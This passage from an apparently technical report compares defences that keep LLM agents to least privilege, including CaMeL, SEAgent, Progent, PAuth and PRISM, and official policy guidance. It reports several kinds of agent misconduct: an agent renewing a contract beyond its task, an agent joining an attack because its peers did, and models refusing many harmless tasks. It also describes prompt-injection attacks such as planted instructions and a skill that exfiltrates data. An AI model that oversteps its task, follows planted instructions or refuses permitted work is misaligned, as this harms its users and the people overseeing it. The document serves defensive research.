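The security result is also somewhat overstated, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, and a company doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face. They also left restricted answers out of the main test, so the results don't show how well restricted answers work.

### CaMeL and plans made before reading

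CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further by having the agent plan the whole task before it reads anything untrusted. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that one model makes the plan from the user's request alone, and a second model, without tools, processes the untrusted data. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the company's rules before every tool call. Christodorescu and colleagues note that because the plan is a computer program, ordinary code analysis can check it against the user's goal. Hostile text may affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step.

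The agent also can't add a step when it learns something legitimate that the plan doesn't cover. For example, the support agent might plan to look up a late parcel and reply, then learn that the courier has returned the parcel to the warehouse. The agent can't ask the warehouse to send it again unless the plan includes a branch for that.

A fixed plan can also run with the wrong values. In a test described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, a homeowner asked an agent running CaMeL to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message claiming a different ID, and the agent gave the attacker access without departing from its plan. A rule that the ID must come from a trusted source would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the homeowner's request, since the ID was only in the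 message. The retailer has a better option because its ticket system already records which customer opened the ticket.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found another gap when several agents work together. In their example, an attacker has planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent retrieves the applicants' details, an orchestrating agent summarises them, and a third agent is meant to send the summary to a colleague. The orchestrator pastes the summary, which carries the planted instruction, into its request to the third agent. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, plans accordingly, and emails the applicants' details to an outsider, although all three agents are running CaMeL.

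As a remedy, the researchers propose multi-CaMeL, which gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks for each model.

| Defence | GPT-4.1: attacks / tasks | GPT-5.5: attacks / tasks | Claude Fable 5: attacks / tasks |
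|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% / 78.4% | 0.0% / 86.6% | 1.5% / 69.1% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.5% / 38.1% | 0.0% / 73.2% | 0.0% / 53.6% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% / 24.7% | 0.0% / 66.0% | 0.0% / 52.6% |

In each cell, the first figure is the share of attacks that succeeded and the second is the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. Across all five models in the study, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. Fable 5's completion figures are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without a defence and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

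Multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task completion rate by about 21 percentage points and prevented no attacks in the test, because the model had already resisted them all. The defence may still have value, since Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt their wording succeeded against every leading model. The loss in completed work also depends on the type of task. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5's completion rate fell only from 87.5% to 79.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may lose less.

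The researchers tested CaMeL without rules about who may receive which data, so the completion rates don't account for tasks those rules would block. A company with confidential records needs such rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, a hostile instruction can make it send sensitive data in a plausible message. Even when the agent follows a fixed plan that includes a reply, the reply can still contain the wrong record.

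### SEAgent's rules for paths

The SEAgent framework, described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, checks the path that led to each tool call without changing how the agent plans. A company labels every tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are private or trustworthy. Each rule specifies a path through those labels and whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. One rule in the paper denies any moderately or highly sensitive change that follows a read from an unfiltered outside source. Another stops the agent from sending an email after it has read highly sensitive personal data.

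SEAgent stopped every attack in its tests, which included AgentDojo, and reports about the same task success as an undefended agent. It measured task success on benchmarks other than AgentDojo, so the results don't show how many AgentDojo tasks its rules would have blocked. This limits the comparison with FIDES and CaMeL, although SEAgent's results look much better. SEAgent also allows any call that matches no rule, so a dangerous path that nobody anticipated would go through.

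SEAgent clears the agent's context and the record of its path after each exchange with the user. If it kept both, a web search in one exchange could block an unrelated request in the next. If it cleared only the record, hostile text from the search could stay in the context without a label. A separate model picks out earlier material that the next request needs, and SEAgent restores that material and its history.

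### Newer systems and the spread of labels

Later systems have tried to keep the security of label tracking while less often stopping approved work, with mixed results. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which doesn't need separate planning and execution. It blocked every AgentDojo attack except in one travel trial, where the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that recommended another one. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack, although the policy allowed the agent to show users public reviews. TACIT's completion rates were in a similar range to CaMeL's.

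*SPA* (2026) extends flow control to agents that keep working across several requests. On single requests, its planning method alone let through four of 949 attacks. Adding flow control stopped those four but reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of trials ended in a refusal, usually because the agent tried to pass an untrusted tool's output to a call that required trusted input. For a company, the extra protection would be worth the drop in task completion only if one of the four attacks could do serious damage.

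Many such refusals happen because a system labels a call untrusted when no untrusted input influenced it. If the support agent reads a hostile ticket and then looks up a refund rule, a cautious system marks its next call as untrusted even if the ticket had no effect on it. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected each call and drops the labels from the others. This can prevent some false denials, but any label dropped by mistake could let an attack through. With a small open model, Qwen3-8B, Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. A FIDES-style rule still blocked all 34 attack calls in the test.

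Labels can also fail to record an influence. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent leaks through the agent's choice of actions. If the support agent messages the fraud team only when a customer's account is under investigation, anyone who can see that it sent a message can infer the investigation, even if the message itself is harmless. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) adds that FIDES can detect that data had a route from a source to an action, but not how the data affected the model's reasoning along the way. The paper's test cases include text that influences an agent in one session and resurfaces in another. This could happen at the retailer if the agent bases an answer on a hostile ticket and saves that answer in the document store. Unless the saved answer keeps its untrusted label, agents in later sessions will treat it as the company's own advice.

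### The support agent under the strict rule

The support agent can't work unsupervised under the Rule of Two, because answering almost any ticket requires all three properties. Under elastic least privilege, even its baseline would exceed the ceiling. SEAgent's rule on outside sources would block every reply if the retailer labelled replying as a moderately sensitive change, and none if it chose the low label. Surapani and colleagues recommend removing an agent's permission to make changes once it reads untrusted content, until someone authorises it again. On a support desk, that would mean a new authorisation for every ticket.

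The retailer could instead weaken one of the properties. Its connection list already fixes who receives each reply. Meta's guidance allows messages to trusted recipients, but the customer who opened the ticket may be the attacker, so the retailer must also limit the agent to that customer's own records. With both limits in place, an attacker who opens a ticket can get only their own data and whatever support documents the agent can read.

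Another option is to split the agent in two. One agent reads the ticket and has no access to customer records. The other looks up the records and replies, but never sees the ticket. But if the reading agent passes on a summary in ordinary language, the summary can contain a hostile instruction, as it did between the agents running CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if agents can freely turn one tool's results into another agent's instructions, some requests will let untrusted data change the plan, however well each agent is protected on its own.

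The split works much better if the reading agent can pass on only structured fields. Suppose it returns one of four request types (late parcel, billing question, faulty product or other) and an order number. The software accepts the number only if the order belongs to the ticket's customer. For a customer with five orders, the reading agent can send 4 × 5 = 20 different messages. A hostile ticket might get it to choose the wrong one, but it can't use any of the 20 to request another customer's address. The retailer must also keep free text in the order record away from the acting agent, because customers write their own delivery instructions and could hide a command there.

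Structured fields lose the details of a complaint, so the acting agent wouldn't see that a late parcel is a wedding present and has to arrive by Saturday. The retailer could have a model without tools write the reply from the ticket and the order, then have the software send it to the fixed recipient. FIDES supports this arrangement because it can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message. A manipulative customer could still get the model to promise an unapproved refund, so the retailer might add a check for promises about money.

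Finally, the retailer could keep all three properties and have an employee approve each reply. If each check takes 30 seconds, checking 10,000 tickets a day would take about 83 hours, or more than ten people on eight-hour shifts. People who approve that many messages also tend to stop reading them.

| Remedy | Ticket asking for another customer's address | Ordinary late parcel | Unusual complaint |
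|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the recipient only | Attack can still succeed | Works | Works |
| Fix the recipient and limit lookups to that customer | Blocked | Works | Works, unless it involves someone else's order |
| Split the agent, with free text between the parts | Attack can still succeed | Works | Works |
| Split the agent, with structured fields only | Blocked | Works | Goes to an employee |
| Approve every reply | Blocked if the employee notices | Works after a wait | Works after a wait |

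The best choice for most tickets is probably to fix the recipient and limit lookups to that customer. This blocks the theft of other people's data and interferes with the fewest honest requests. Structured fields make more sense for actions with larger consequences, such as starting a refund, because a choice from a short list is easier to check than a paragraph of reasoning. Approval is practical if the retailer reserves it for tickets that the other limits send to an employee.

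### Limits on accumulated information

An agent can follow all of these rules and still learn more than anyone intended. Surapani and colleagues (2026) compared ten families of security mechanisms against seven requirements for agent authorization. One requirement was that an agent's task should limit the total information the agent gathers and combines, as well as each separate access. This was the only requirement that no family met more than partially, and eight of the ten didn't address it at all. Surapani and colleagues identify it as one of two main gaps, along with enforcement at each tool call.

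Information-flow control was one of the two families with a partial rating, and the earlier example of a delivery address and a remark about holiday dates shows why. Support staff may read both, so a label system also lets them read the two together. The company could write a rule for that pair, but only if someone had anticipated the combination.

Researchers met a similar problem in statistical databases. Someone who asks for the total salary of ten employees, and then of nine of them, can work out the tenth person's salary, even though both queries were allowed. Surapani and colleagues warn that the database remedies, such as adding random noise to answers, don't transfer directly to agents that combine emails, records and chat messages.

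Two of the review's authors assigned the ratings from the sources they had collected, which run to mid-2026, so a mechanism outside those sources may do better. Elastic least privilege came later. Its budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but doesn't measure what the agent has learned.

The retailer could set a crude limit by allowing each session to open only one customer's record. That would stop an agent from collecting thousands of addresses at once, but an employee could still run the agent on hundreds of tickets and compile the results. The retailer could set a better limit by comparing everything the agent has gathered with what its task required, but it would first have to work out what each task requires.

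## Working out which access a sanctioned task needs

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something nobody asked for. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The company may already allow payments of that size to that vendor, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, and the company only asked the agent to process invoices.

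An employee would recognise a renewal as a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop because a renewal falls outside its rules. But an agent may infer that the renewal helps with its task and go ahead.

A payment is permitted if the company's systems would accept it, but it's authorised only if someone gave the agent a task that includes it. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Beyond OAuth* with a spending cap. If a company caps an agent's payments at $500 and a user tells the agent to pay $100, the cap doesn't entitle the agent to pay $499.

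To close this gap, the company has to work out what access each task needs and limit the task to that. Too narrow a limit causes false denials, while too wide a limit leaves the agent with spare access, and it may well choose the broader tool. The available methods start from different information and lead to different mistakes.

| Method | What goes in | What decides | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|
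| Rules written by hand | Someone's knowledge of the job | Fixed rules | Blocks work the author didn't foresee |
| Rules generated from the request | The user's words | A language model writes the rules and ordinary software enforces them | Misreads or can't complete a vague request |
| Filtering at each step | The task's progress and a risk label for each tool | Software, sometimes with a model as judge | Follows a wrong label |
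| Checks on packaged skills | A skill's instructions and code | Test runs with an action removed | Misjudges whether the task still succeeded |
| Past logs | Records of earlier calls | How often agents used each tool | Drops rare tools and keeps habitual ones |
| Switching tools off | Test tasks in a sandbox | The change in the success rate | Misses tasks that the tests left out |

Researchers have tested these methods on different tasks, models and attacks, so a lower attack rate for one doesn't show that it's better than another.

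### Rules written by hand

The retailer could write a rule for each kind of ticket. For a late parcel, the rule would allow the support agent to look up this customer's orders, open the courier's tracking page and reply to this customer. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) uses rules like these in its experiments. A reviewed list gives the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the service checks every request against it. The model can't write or extend the list. If the service refuses a request, the agent learns of the refusal and can try to recover.

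Such rules can be very effective when the people writing them know which tools to trust. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that enforces rules about tools and their arguments. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, attacks succeeded 70.3% of the time without a defence and never under rules the researchers wrote by hand.

Rules cause more trouble on tasks they weren't written for. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, wrote Progent rules for each class of task in three benchmarks. Agents completed 76.3% of tasks under these rules, compared with 79.4% with full access, and the researchers attribute the drop to tasks the rules didn't cover. In a separate test with 486 attacks, the share in which the agent carried out a high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 20.5%. The researchers wrote these rules as a comparison for their own method, so a company that knows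 its work well might write better ones. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls writing Progent's rules by hand error-prone, even with the system's checking tools.

### Rules generated from the request

A general office assistant gets too many kinds of requests for people to write rules for each one, so Progent can also have a language model write the rules. The model reads the user's request and lists the tools and arguments needed to carry it out. Ordinary software then blocks any call that isn't on the list.

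Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a team chat service, so the model proposes adding permission to read mail and post on Slack. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting permission to that one recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, but the rules don't allow the agent to send email.

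A hostile email might also lead the model to propose that permission. Progent therefore runs each proposed change through a solver, a program that can prove whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. Progent applies narrower rules automatically, but wider ones need approval from a person or a preset policy. Only 6% of the changes in the researchers' AgentDojo tests needed approval.

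In tests where GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote Progent's rules, 1.0% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, compared with 39.9% when the agent had no defence. On ASB, Progent let through 3.9% of attacks, compared with 70.3% without it. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks.

The gain came from the model writing sensible rules rather than from the approval step, since the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. Attack success on AgentDojo fell further when they refused all expansions, and it fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved an attacker's tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one. The AgentDojo tests allowed non-sensitive read-only tools for every task, so they provide little evidence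 about whether Progent stops unnecessary reading.

Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, checks the exact values in a call. An ordinary OAuth permission to transfer money covers any amount and any recipient. Under PAuth, the user signs the text of the task, and each service involved receives a copy. Each service's own language model translates the text into a short program, and ordinary software uses that program to work out which call the service should receive.

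In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs that figure, so the agent can't alter it. Chase checks the signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, calculates that a quarter of it is $300, and accepts a payment of that amount to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first.

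Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 improper calls, which changed a value, used the wrong tool or skipped a condition. It blocked all 634. It also let all 100 tasks run without interrupting the user, but only after the researchers had filled in missing details, such as the new amount in a request to update a rent payment. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without interruption. Real requests are probably worded more like the originals.

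PAuth also requires each service to run a language model, at a cost of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task in the tests. Each service sees the text of the user's task, so a supplier of parcel tracking would learn what the customer had complained about.

Both systems assume that the attacker didn't write the request, which is a problem for the support agent. The employee only says "answer this ticket", and the customer supplies the details. If a model writes the rules from the ticket, a hostile customer can influence the agent's permissions. If it writes them from the employee's words alone, the agent needs its permissions expanded for nearly everything it does after reading the ticket. The retailer would do better with fixed rules for each type of ticket, plus an account number supplied by the ticket system. Generated rules make more sense for an assistant whose user describes the whole task.

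### Filtering tools at each step

An agent may need to send an email at the end of a task but not while it's reading a stranger's message. Some systems therefore re-evaluate at every step which tools the agent can use.

Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, begin before deployment by running the agent's tools to find out what each one does. They label every tool as low or high risk, and by default a tool is high risk if it changes something. During a task, the agent proposes its next calls and the software responds according to their labels:

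- If all the calls are low risk, the agent keeps every low-risk tool.
- If all are high risk, it gets only the tools it proposed.
- If it proposes a mixture, it has to leave the high-risk calls for a later step.

A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It receives a summary of the request and the progress so far, but not the agent's reasoning, so a hijacked agent can't use that reasoning to influence the decision. The summary includes what the tools returned, so hostile text in those results may still influence the second model.

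On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM allowed fewer successful attacks than the undefended agent and completed more tasks, whether or not it was under attack. It took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much. Betser and colleagues also compare it favourably with Progent and CaMeL, but they took those systems' results from the original papers instead of running the systems under the same conditions.

The default labels would work badly for the support agent. Looking up a customer changes no data, so the defaults would let the agent look up anyone at any time, and only the judge could stop it from putting another customer's address in a reply. The retailer could label lookups as high risk, but the judge would then have to review most steps of most tickets.

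*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes risk-aware causal gating, a method that hides each tool until the agent both needs it and is authorized to use it. The method requires a description of each tool's inputs, outputs and risk. Software searches for the most efficient path from the information the agent has to the goal, and shows the agent only the next tool on that path. A risky tool also stays hidden until a trusted step has established a particular fact, such as a confirmed recipient. For example, an agent summarising a colleague's email never sees the sending tool, while an agent answering the email sees it only after the recipient is confirmed.

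A path's score is its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, and lower is better. Risk is 0 for a read-only tool, 1 for a reversible change, and 4 for an irreversible or outside action. The company chooses λ, which sets how many extra steps the software will accept to avoid risk.

| Path | Steps | Risk | Cost at λ = 0.5 | Cost at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four read-only steps | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
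| One high-risk shortcut | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

At λ = 0.5, the software chooses the shortcut, which the agent isn't authorized to use, and gets stuck. At λ = 2, it takes the safe path. In the researchers' benchmark, the lower setting blocked half of the tasks that required authorization, and the higher setting blocked none.

At the higher setting, no attack led to a high-risk call. Attacks always succeeded when the agent could see all the tools, and succeeded 25% of the time when the software showed the next useful tool without checking its risk. The rate fell from 25% to zero with each of seven commercial and open models, but returned to 25% when the attacker could forge the fact that unlocks a tool.

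These figures partly reflect how Iyer and Suresh Babu built the benchmark. The 25% is the share of their attack tasks (20 of 80) that contained a risky shortcut. Each task also came with its goal already written in the form the software needs. A company would have to translate every request into that form, and doing so is much of the work of deciding what the task includes.

### Checks on packaged skills

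An agent can also exceed its task by following someone else's instructions. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public skill that records periods of focused work and graphs them. When a user asks for last week's graph, the skill also instructs the agent to collect network settings and command history and send them to an outside account.

SkillScope looks for such actions before anyone uses the skill. It maps the steps in the skill's instructions and code, picks out suspicious actions, and writes test requests that should reach them. It then runs the skill twice on each request, once normally and once with the suspicious action disabled. SkillScope treats the action as excessive if a language model judges that the request didn't cover it or that the task still succeeded without it.

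The invoice agent shows why both questions matter. If processing would stop without the signing service, the renewal is necessary, so a test of necessity alone would allow it. But the renewal fails SkillScope's test because the user's request didn't cover it.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 200 skills that people had labelled. It found 95 of the 100 skills with excessive actions and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 without them. It then flagged 6,590 of 68,312 public skills (9.6%).

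SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that an excessive action runs only when the user's request calls for it. Rewriting cut the cases in which an excessive action ran from 472 to 54, and every legitimate task in the test still worked. But the new condition is a written instruction that the agent's model has to interpret, because a fixed keyword check would miss requests that are worded differently. Wu and colleagues tested the rewritten skills against the skills' own behaviour but not against prompt injection, so a company would still need a firm limit on the agent's outbound tools.

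### Past logs and experiments that switch tools off

Companies have long used records of staff permissions to design roles, a practice called role mining. Luo and colleagues applied two role-mining methods to records of agents' tool calls. Agents completed 64.2% of tasks with the permissions from one method and 67.8% with those from the other, compared with 79.4% with full access. The methods dropped tools that agents rarely used but sometimes needed, and kept risky tools that agents used often.

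Frequent use doesn't show that a task needs a tool. One agent in the study had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It used a command terminal to search the logs in 31% of runs, so a method based on frequency would keep the terminal. When the researchers took the terminal away, the agent read copies of the logs from cloud storage and still finished the job. Records of past tool calls are also no help with a new agent, which hasn't made any.

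The researchers' own system, PRISM, measures need by experiment. It runs a task in a sandbox with a tool available and then with the tool switched off, resetting the sandbox each time:

necessity of a tool = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

Suppose the retailer runs this test on late-parcel tickets.

| Tool switched off | Success with it | Success without it | Necessity | Decision |
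|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document store | 90% | 88% | 2 points | Remove |
| Courier tracking | 90% | 30% | 60 points | Keep |

The retailer needs enough runs to tell a small effect from chance. With 100 runs each way, chance alone would typically shift the difference by four or five points, so a measured necessity of two points could really be zero. The 60-point fall would be clear after 20 runs each way.

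The result also depends on which other tools are available. Suppose the agent can find a tracking number in either the order record or the delivery record. Switching off either record might reduce success from 90% to 89%, so each looks removable, but switching off both might reduce it to 20%. Testing every combination isn't feasible, because 20 tools have more than a million combinations. PRISM instead trains a model on 512 sandbox runs per benchmark to predict which sets of tools would be enough. Its predictions were right 88.7% of the time when one or two tools were missing, but 81.4% of the time when 20% to 40% of the tools remained, so they were less reliable for the small sets that least privilege requires.

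PRISM then groups similar tasks into roles, an average of 6.7 in the tests, and gives each role a set of tools. It also accounts for what an attacker could reach from any one tool in the set. A separate program reads the description of each new task and assigns a role. If the right role is uncertain, the program grants only the tools that the two most likely roles share and requires the user to confirm the rest, which happened in 6.8% of sessions.

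Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks and 160 tools from three benchmarks. PRISM reduced the average number of tools from 45.7 to 9.9. Agents completed 78.2% of tasks, compared with 79.4% with full access, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the same 486 attacks used to test the hand-written rules, agents carried out a high-risk action in 6.1% of cases. Most of these cases involved tasks that needed to change something.

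This is good evidence that agents can often do without most of their tools. But Luo and colleagues ran the tests in simulated systems, which return a narrower range of results than real ones, and with models as old as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A newer model may work around a missing tool when an older one couldn't, so a company should repeat the experiments when it changes models.

The experiments also can't show whether an action is authorised. If the invoice agent's test tasks included a lapsed subscription, switching off payments would make those tasks fail, and PRISM would count the payment tool as necessary whether or not the agent was authorised to make payments. The company therefore has to decide what counts as success before it runs the experiments.

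### Rare tasks that matter

Experiments and logs both tend to miss a tool that's vital for a few tasks. Suppose one ticket in 1,000 requires the support agent to freeze an account because a customer reports that someone has broken into it. If the retailer tests 300 randomly chosen tickets, there's a 74% chance that none needs the account-freezing tool (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), in which case the experiment would show no loss from removing it.

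A larger sample doesn't solve the problem if the retailer looks only at the average. Across 10,000 tickets, removing the tool would reduce the success rate by about 0.1 percentage points, much less than the two-point fall that marked the document store as removable. Yet ten customers a day would still have a stranger in their accounts. PRISM allows this mistake because it requires each role's tools to be enough for its tasks only on average, so a few tasks can fail completely.

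The retailer should therefore list its rare but serious tickets by hand and test each kind separately. It could create a role for break-in reports and grant the freezing tool only to that role instead of to every session, although an agent handling such a report under the wrong role would still lack the tool.

### What small error rates cost

Even a low false-denial rate per call can interrupt a lot of work, because a task may involve many calls. If each legitimate call has a probability p of being wrongly denied, and errors are independent, a task with n legitimate calls has at least one false denial with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

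| Legitimate calls per task | Tasks interrupted at a 1% rate | Tasks interrupted at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |

If each of the retailer's 10,000 daily tickets took 20 calls, a 1% rate would interrupt about 1,800 tickets a day and a 0.1% rate about 200. An interrupted ticket can still succeed, since the agent may find another permitted route or ask for more access. But people who face constant interruptions may switch the limit off.

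Errors are usually correlated. A rule that wrongly blocks a tool will block it each time the agent tries, so the denials fall on fewer tickets. At a 1% error rate, the retailer would see 2,000 false denials a day. If there were five per affected ticket, they would affect 400 tickets instead of 1,800. Those tickets would be harder to complete, though, because retrying wouldn't help.

The published tests are too small to establish error rates this low. PAuth let all 100 of its fully described tasks run, but a system that wrongly interrupted 3% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of letting all 100 run. To be reasonably confident that its own false-denial rate is below 0.1% per call, the retailer would need about 3,000 legitimate calls without a false denial. At 20 calls per ticket, that's 150 ordinary tickets if errors are independent, and considerably more if they come in groups.

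## Approvals, exceptions and organisation-wide policy

None of these methods gives the right access for every task, so a company has to decide what happens when a rule is wrong or no rule applies. A single team can settle such cases as they come up, but a company with hundreds of agents needs a policy that covers the default, the exceptions and the removal of unused access. It can choose among four broad policies.

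| Policy | What happens to an action nobody has considered | What the retailer's support agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse by default, with listed exceptions | The system refuses it | Handle the listed kinds of ticket and pass the rest to employees |
| Permit by default, with monitoring | It goes ahead and appears in a log | Handle almost every ticket, including hostile ones, until someone steps in |
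| Tiers by impact | The likely harm determines the check | Answer most tickets alone and wait for approval on refunds |
| No agents for sensitive work | It can't involve sensitive data | Answer general questions without opening customer records |

### Refusing or permitting by default

A company that blocks agents from doing anything it hasn't approved gets some protection against attacks it hasn't foreseen. If a supplier's update adds a tool for sending data to a connector, the agent can't use the tool until someone approves it. This policy slows new and unusual work, because someone has to notice each missing permission and add it to the approved list. Until then, employees do the work themselves or look for a way around the rule. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools the company governs less closely. Blocking by default therefore suits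 stable, repetitive jobs in which mistakes do serious harm, but it would frustrate a research team whose tasks change every week.

Permitting by default makes sense when nobody can list in advance what an agent will need. New tasks work immediately, and the company can use the logs to write rules later. This is reasonable if the company can undo whatever the agent does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in auto mode the coding agent can edit files in the project folder without a further check, because developers can review those edits through version control.

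But monitoring can't undo a disclosure. The attacker in the Drift breach copied Cloudflare's support cases within minutes, and most alerts at a busy support desk would be false alarms. FedScoop's opinion article *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* argues that visibility alone doesn't control behaviour and that systems should deny requests outside an agent's role. The retailer could sensibly permit and monitor an agent that drafts product descriptions from public information, but not one that reads customer records and writes to strangers.

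### Matching the check to the possible harm

With tiers, the company reserves its strictest checks for the actions that could do the most damage. The retailer might sort its support agent's actions like this:

| Tier | Actions | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Read a manual, draft a reply | None beyond logging |
| Moderate | Open this customer's order, send a reply | Software confirms the customer and recipient |
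| High | Pay a refund, change an email address | An employee approves |
| Forbidden | Delete logs, change its own permissions | The system always refuses |

This makes human review practical. If 2% of the retailer's 10,000 daily tickets reach the high tier and each takes two minutes to check, employees spend less than seven hours a day on approvals, compared with about 83 hours if they checked every reply.

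Tiers work badly when the company classifies each action in isolation, so an action's tier should depend on what else the agent can do in the session. The company also has to decide whether to allow actions that nobody has classified. Refusing them is safer, and employees can still get their work done if the company grants exceptions quickly.

For most companies with a mix of agents, tiers are probably the best overall policy. They allow permissive rules for reversible work and strict ones for payments, but they take more work because actions have to be classified and the classification kept up to date.

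A company that bans agents from sensitive work doesn't have to rely on any of these controls there. An agent that can't open payroll records can't leak them, even if an attacker's message tricks it. A ban is also easy to explain and check, which helps a company that lacks the staff to run gateways and review exceptions. It suits work where an error would do serious harm and an agent would save little, such as handling a few legal disputes a year.

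The retailer would lose a lot, because its agent could explain the refund rules but couldn't tell customers where their parcels are. Employees would have to answer those questions, and some might paste records into an unapproved AI tool to save time. The retailer could avoid part of the loss by using a fixed program for simple parcel queries.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The strictest official advice comes from cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), says organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The US agency CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance groups the risks into five categories and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

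| Risk | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool it uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permission checks from when it started. An attacker uses those old approvals to reach account functions, then moves on to the billing and refund agents. |
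| Behaviour | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. It deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. |
| Structure | Agents pass unclear work back and forth until the system is strained. One then picks a harmful tool, whose instructions spread to another agent. |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a mistaken payment, and scattered logs don't show which of them caused it. |

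The agencies say that an agent's permissions directly determine how much risk it can introduce. They recommend checking authorization on every request, issuing credentials for powerful actions only when needed, and refusing any agent that isn't in a trusted registry. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges.

The agencies warn that one error can spread through connected agents and tools, and that analysing each component separately isn't enough. They recommend using separate agents for different functions, with strict limits on what passes between them. They also suggest using safety engineering methods to check the whole system for dangerous interactions as well as faulty parts.

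The guidance is less consistent about whether companies should eventually give agents riskier tasks. The introduction limits agents to low-risk tasks, while the conclusion advises "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks" and deploying agents incrementally. The document also explains how to approve high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never performed them. A company could reasonably treat the restriction as applying only until controls and standards improve. On a strict reading, the retailer's agent shouldn't have access to customer records.

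The agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide when an action needs human approval. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. Agreement among agents may be weak protection if they share a model or read the same hostile text. Agents can also follow one another's example. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* describes how METR, an AI evaluation organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident. In its recorded reasoning, one agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

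The guidance doesn't measure how much risk its recommendations remove or how much work they block. It recommends caution because current tests and standards are immature, which is a good reason to keep early deployments small but doesn't show where the limit should be.

### Advice from OpenAI, Microsoft and NIST

OpenAI and Microsoft sell agents, so they benefit when companies use more of them. Neither advises keeping agents away from sensitive work. OpenAI suggests starting with a clearly defined purpose and expanding access as the company gains evidence that the agent's limits work. Before each expansion, the security team should record how the agent could fail or be abused, and confirm that the team can still monitor and stop the agent. OpenAI also recommends an independent check before an agent sends money, changes records or contacts customers. That would cover every reply from the support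 agent, though much of that check could be a rule that fixes the recipient.

Microsoft recommends that within 30 to 90 days, companies list their agents' identities, remove broad roles, limit tools and set up full audit logs, all before expanding deployments. It also recommends extra approval for deletions, exports and changes to privileges, and warns against granting an administrator role to get a pilot project working and then never reducing it. Microsoft sells identity and security products that can do much of this work, but a company could follow most of the advice using other suppliers' products.

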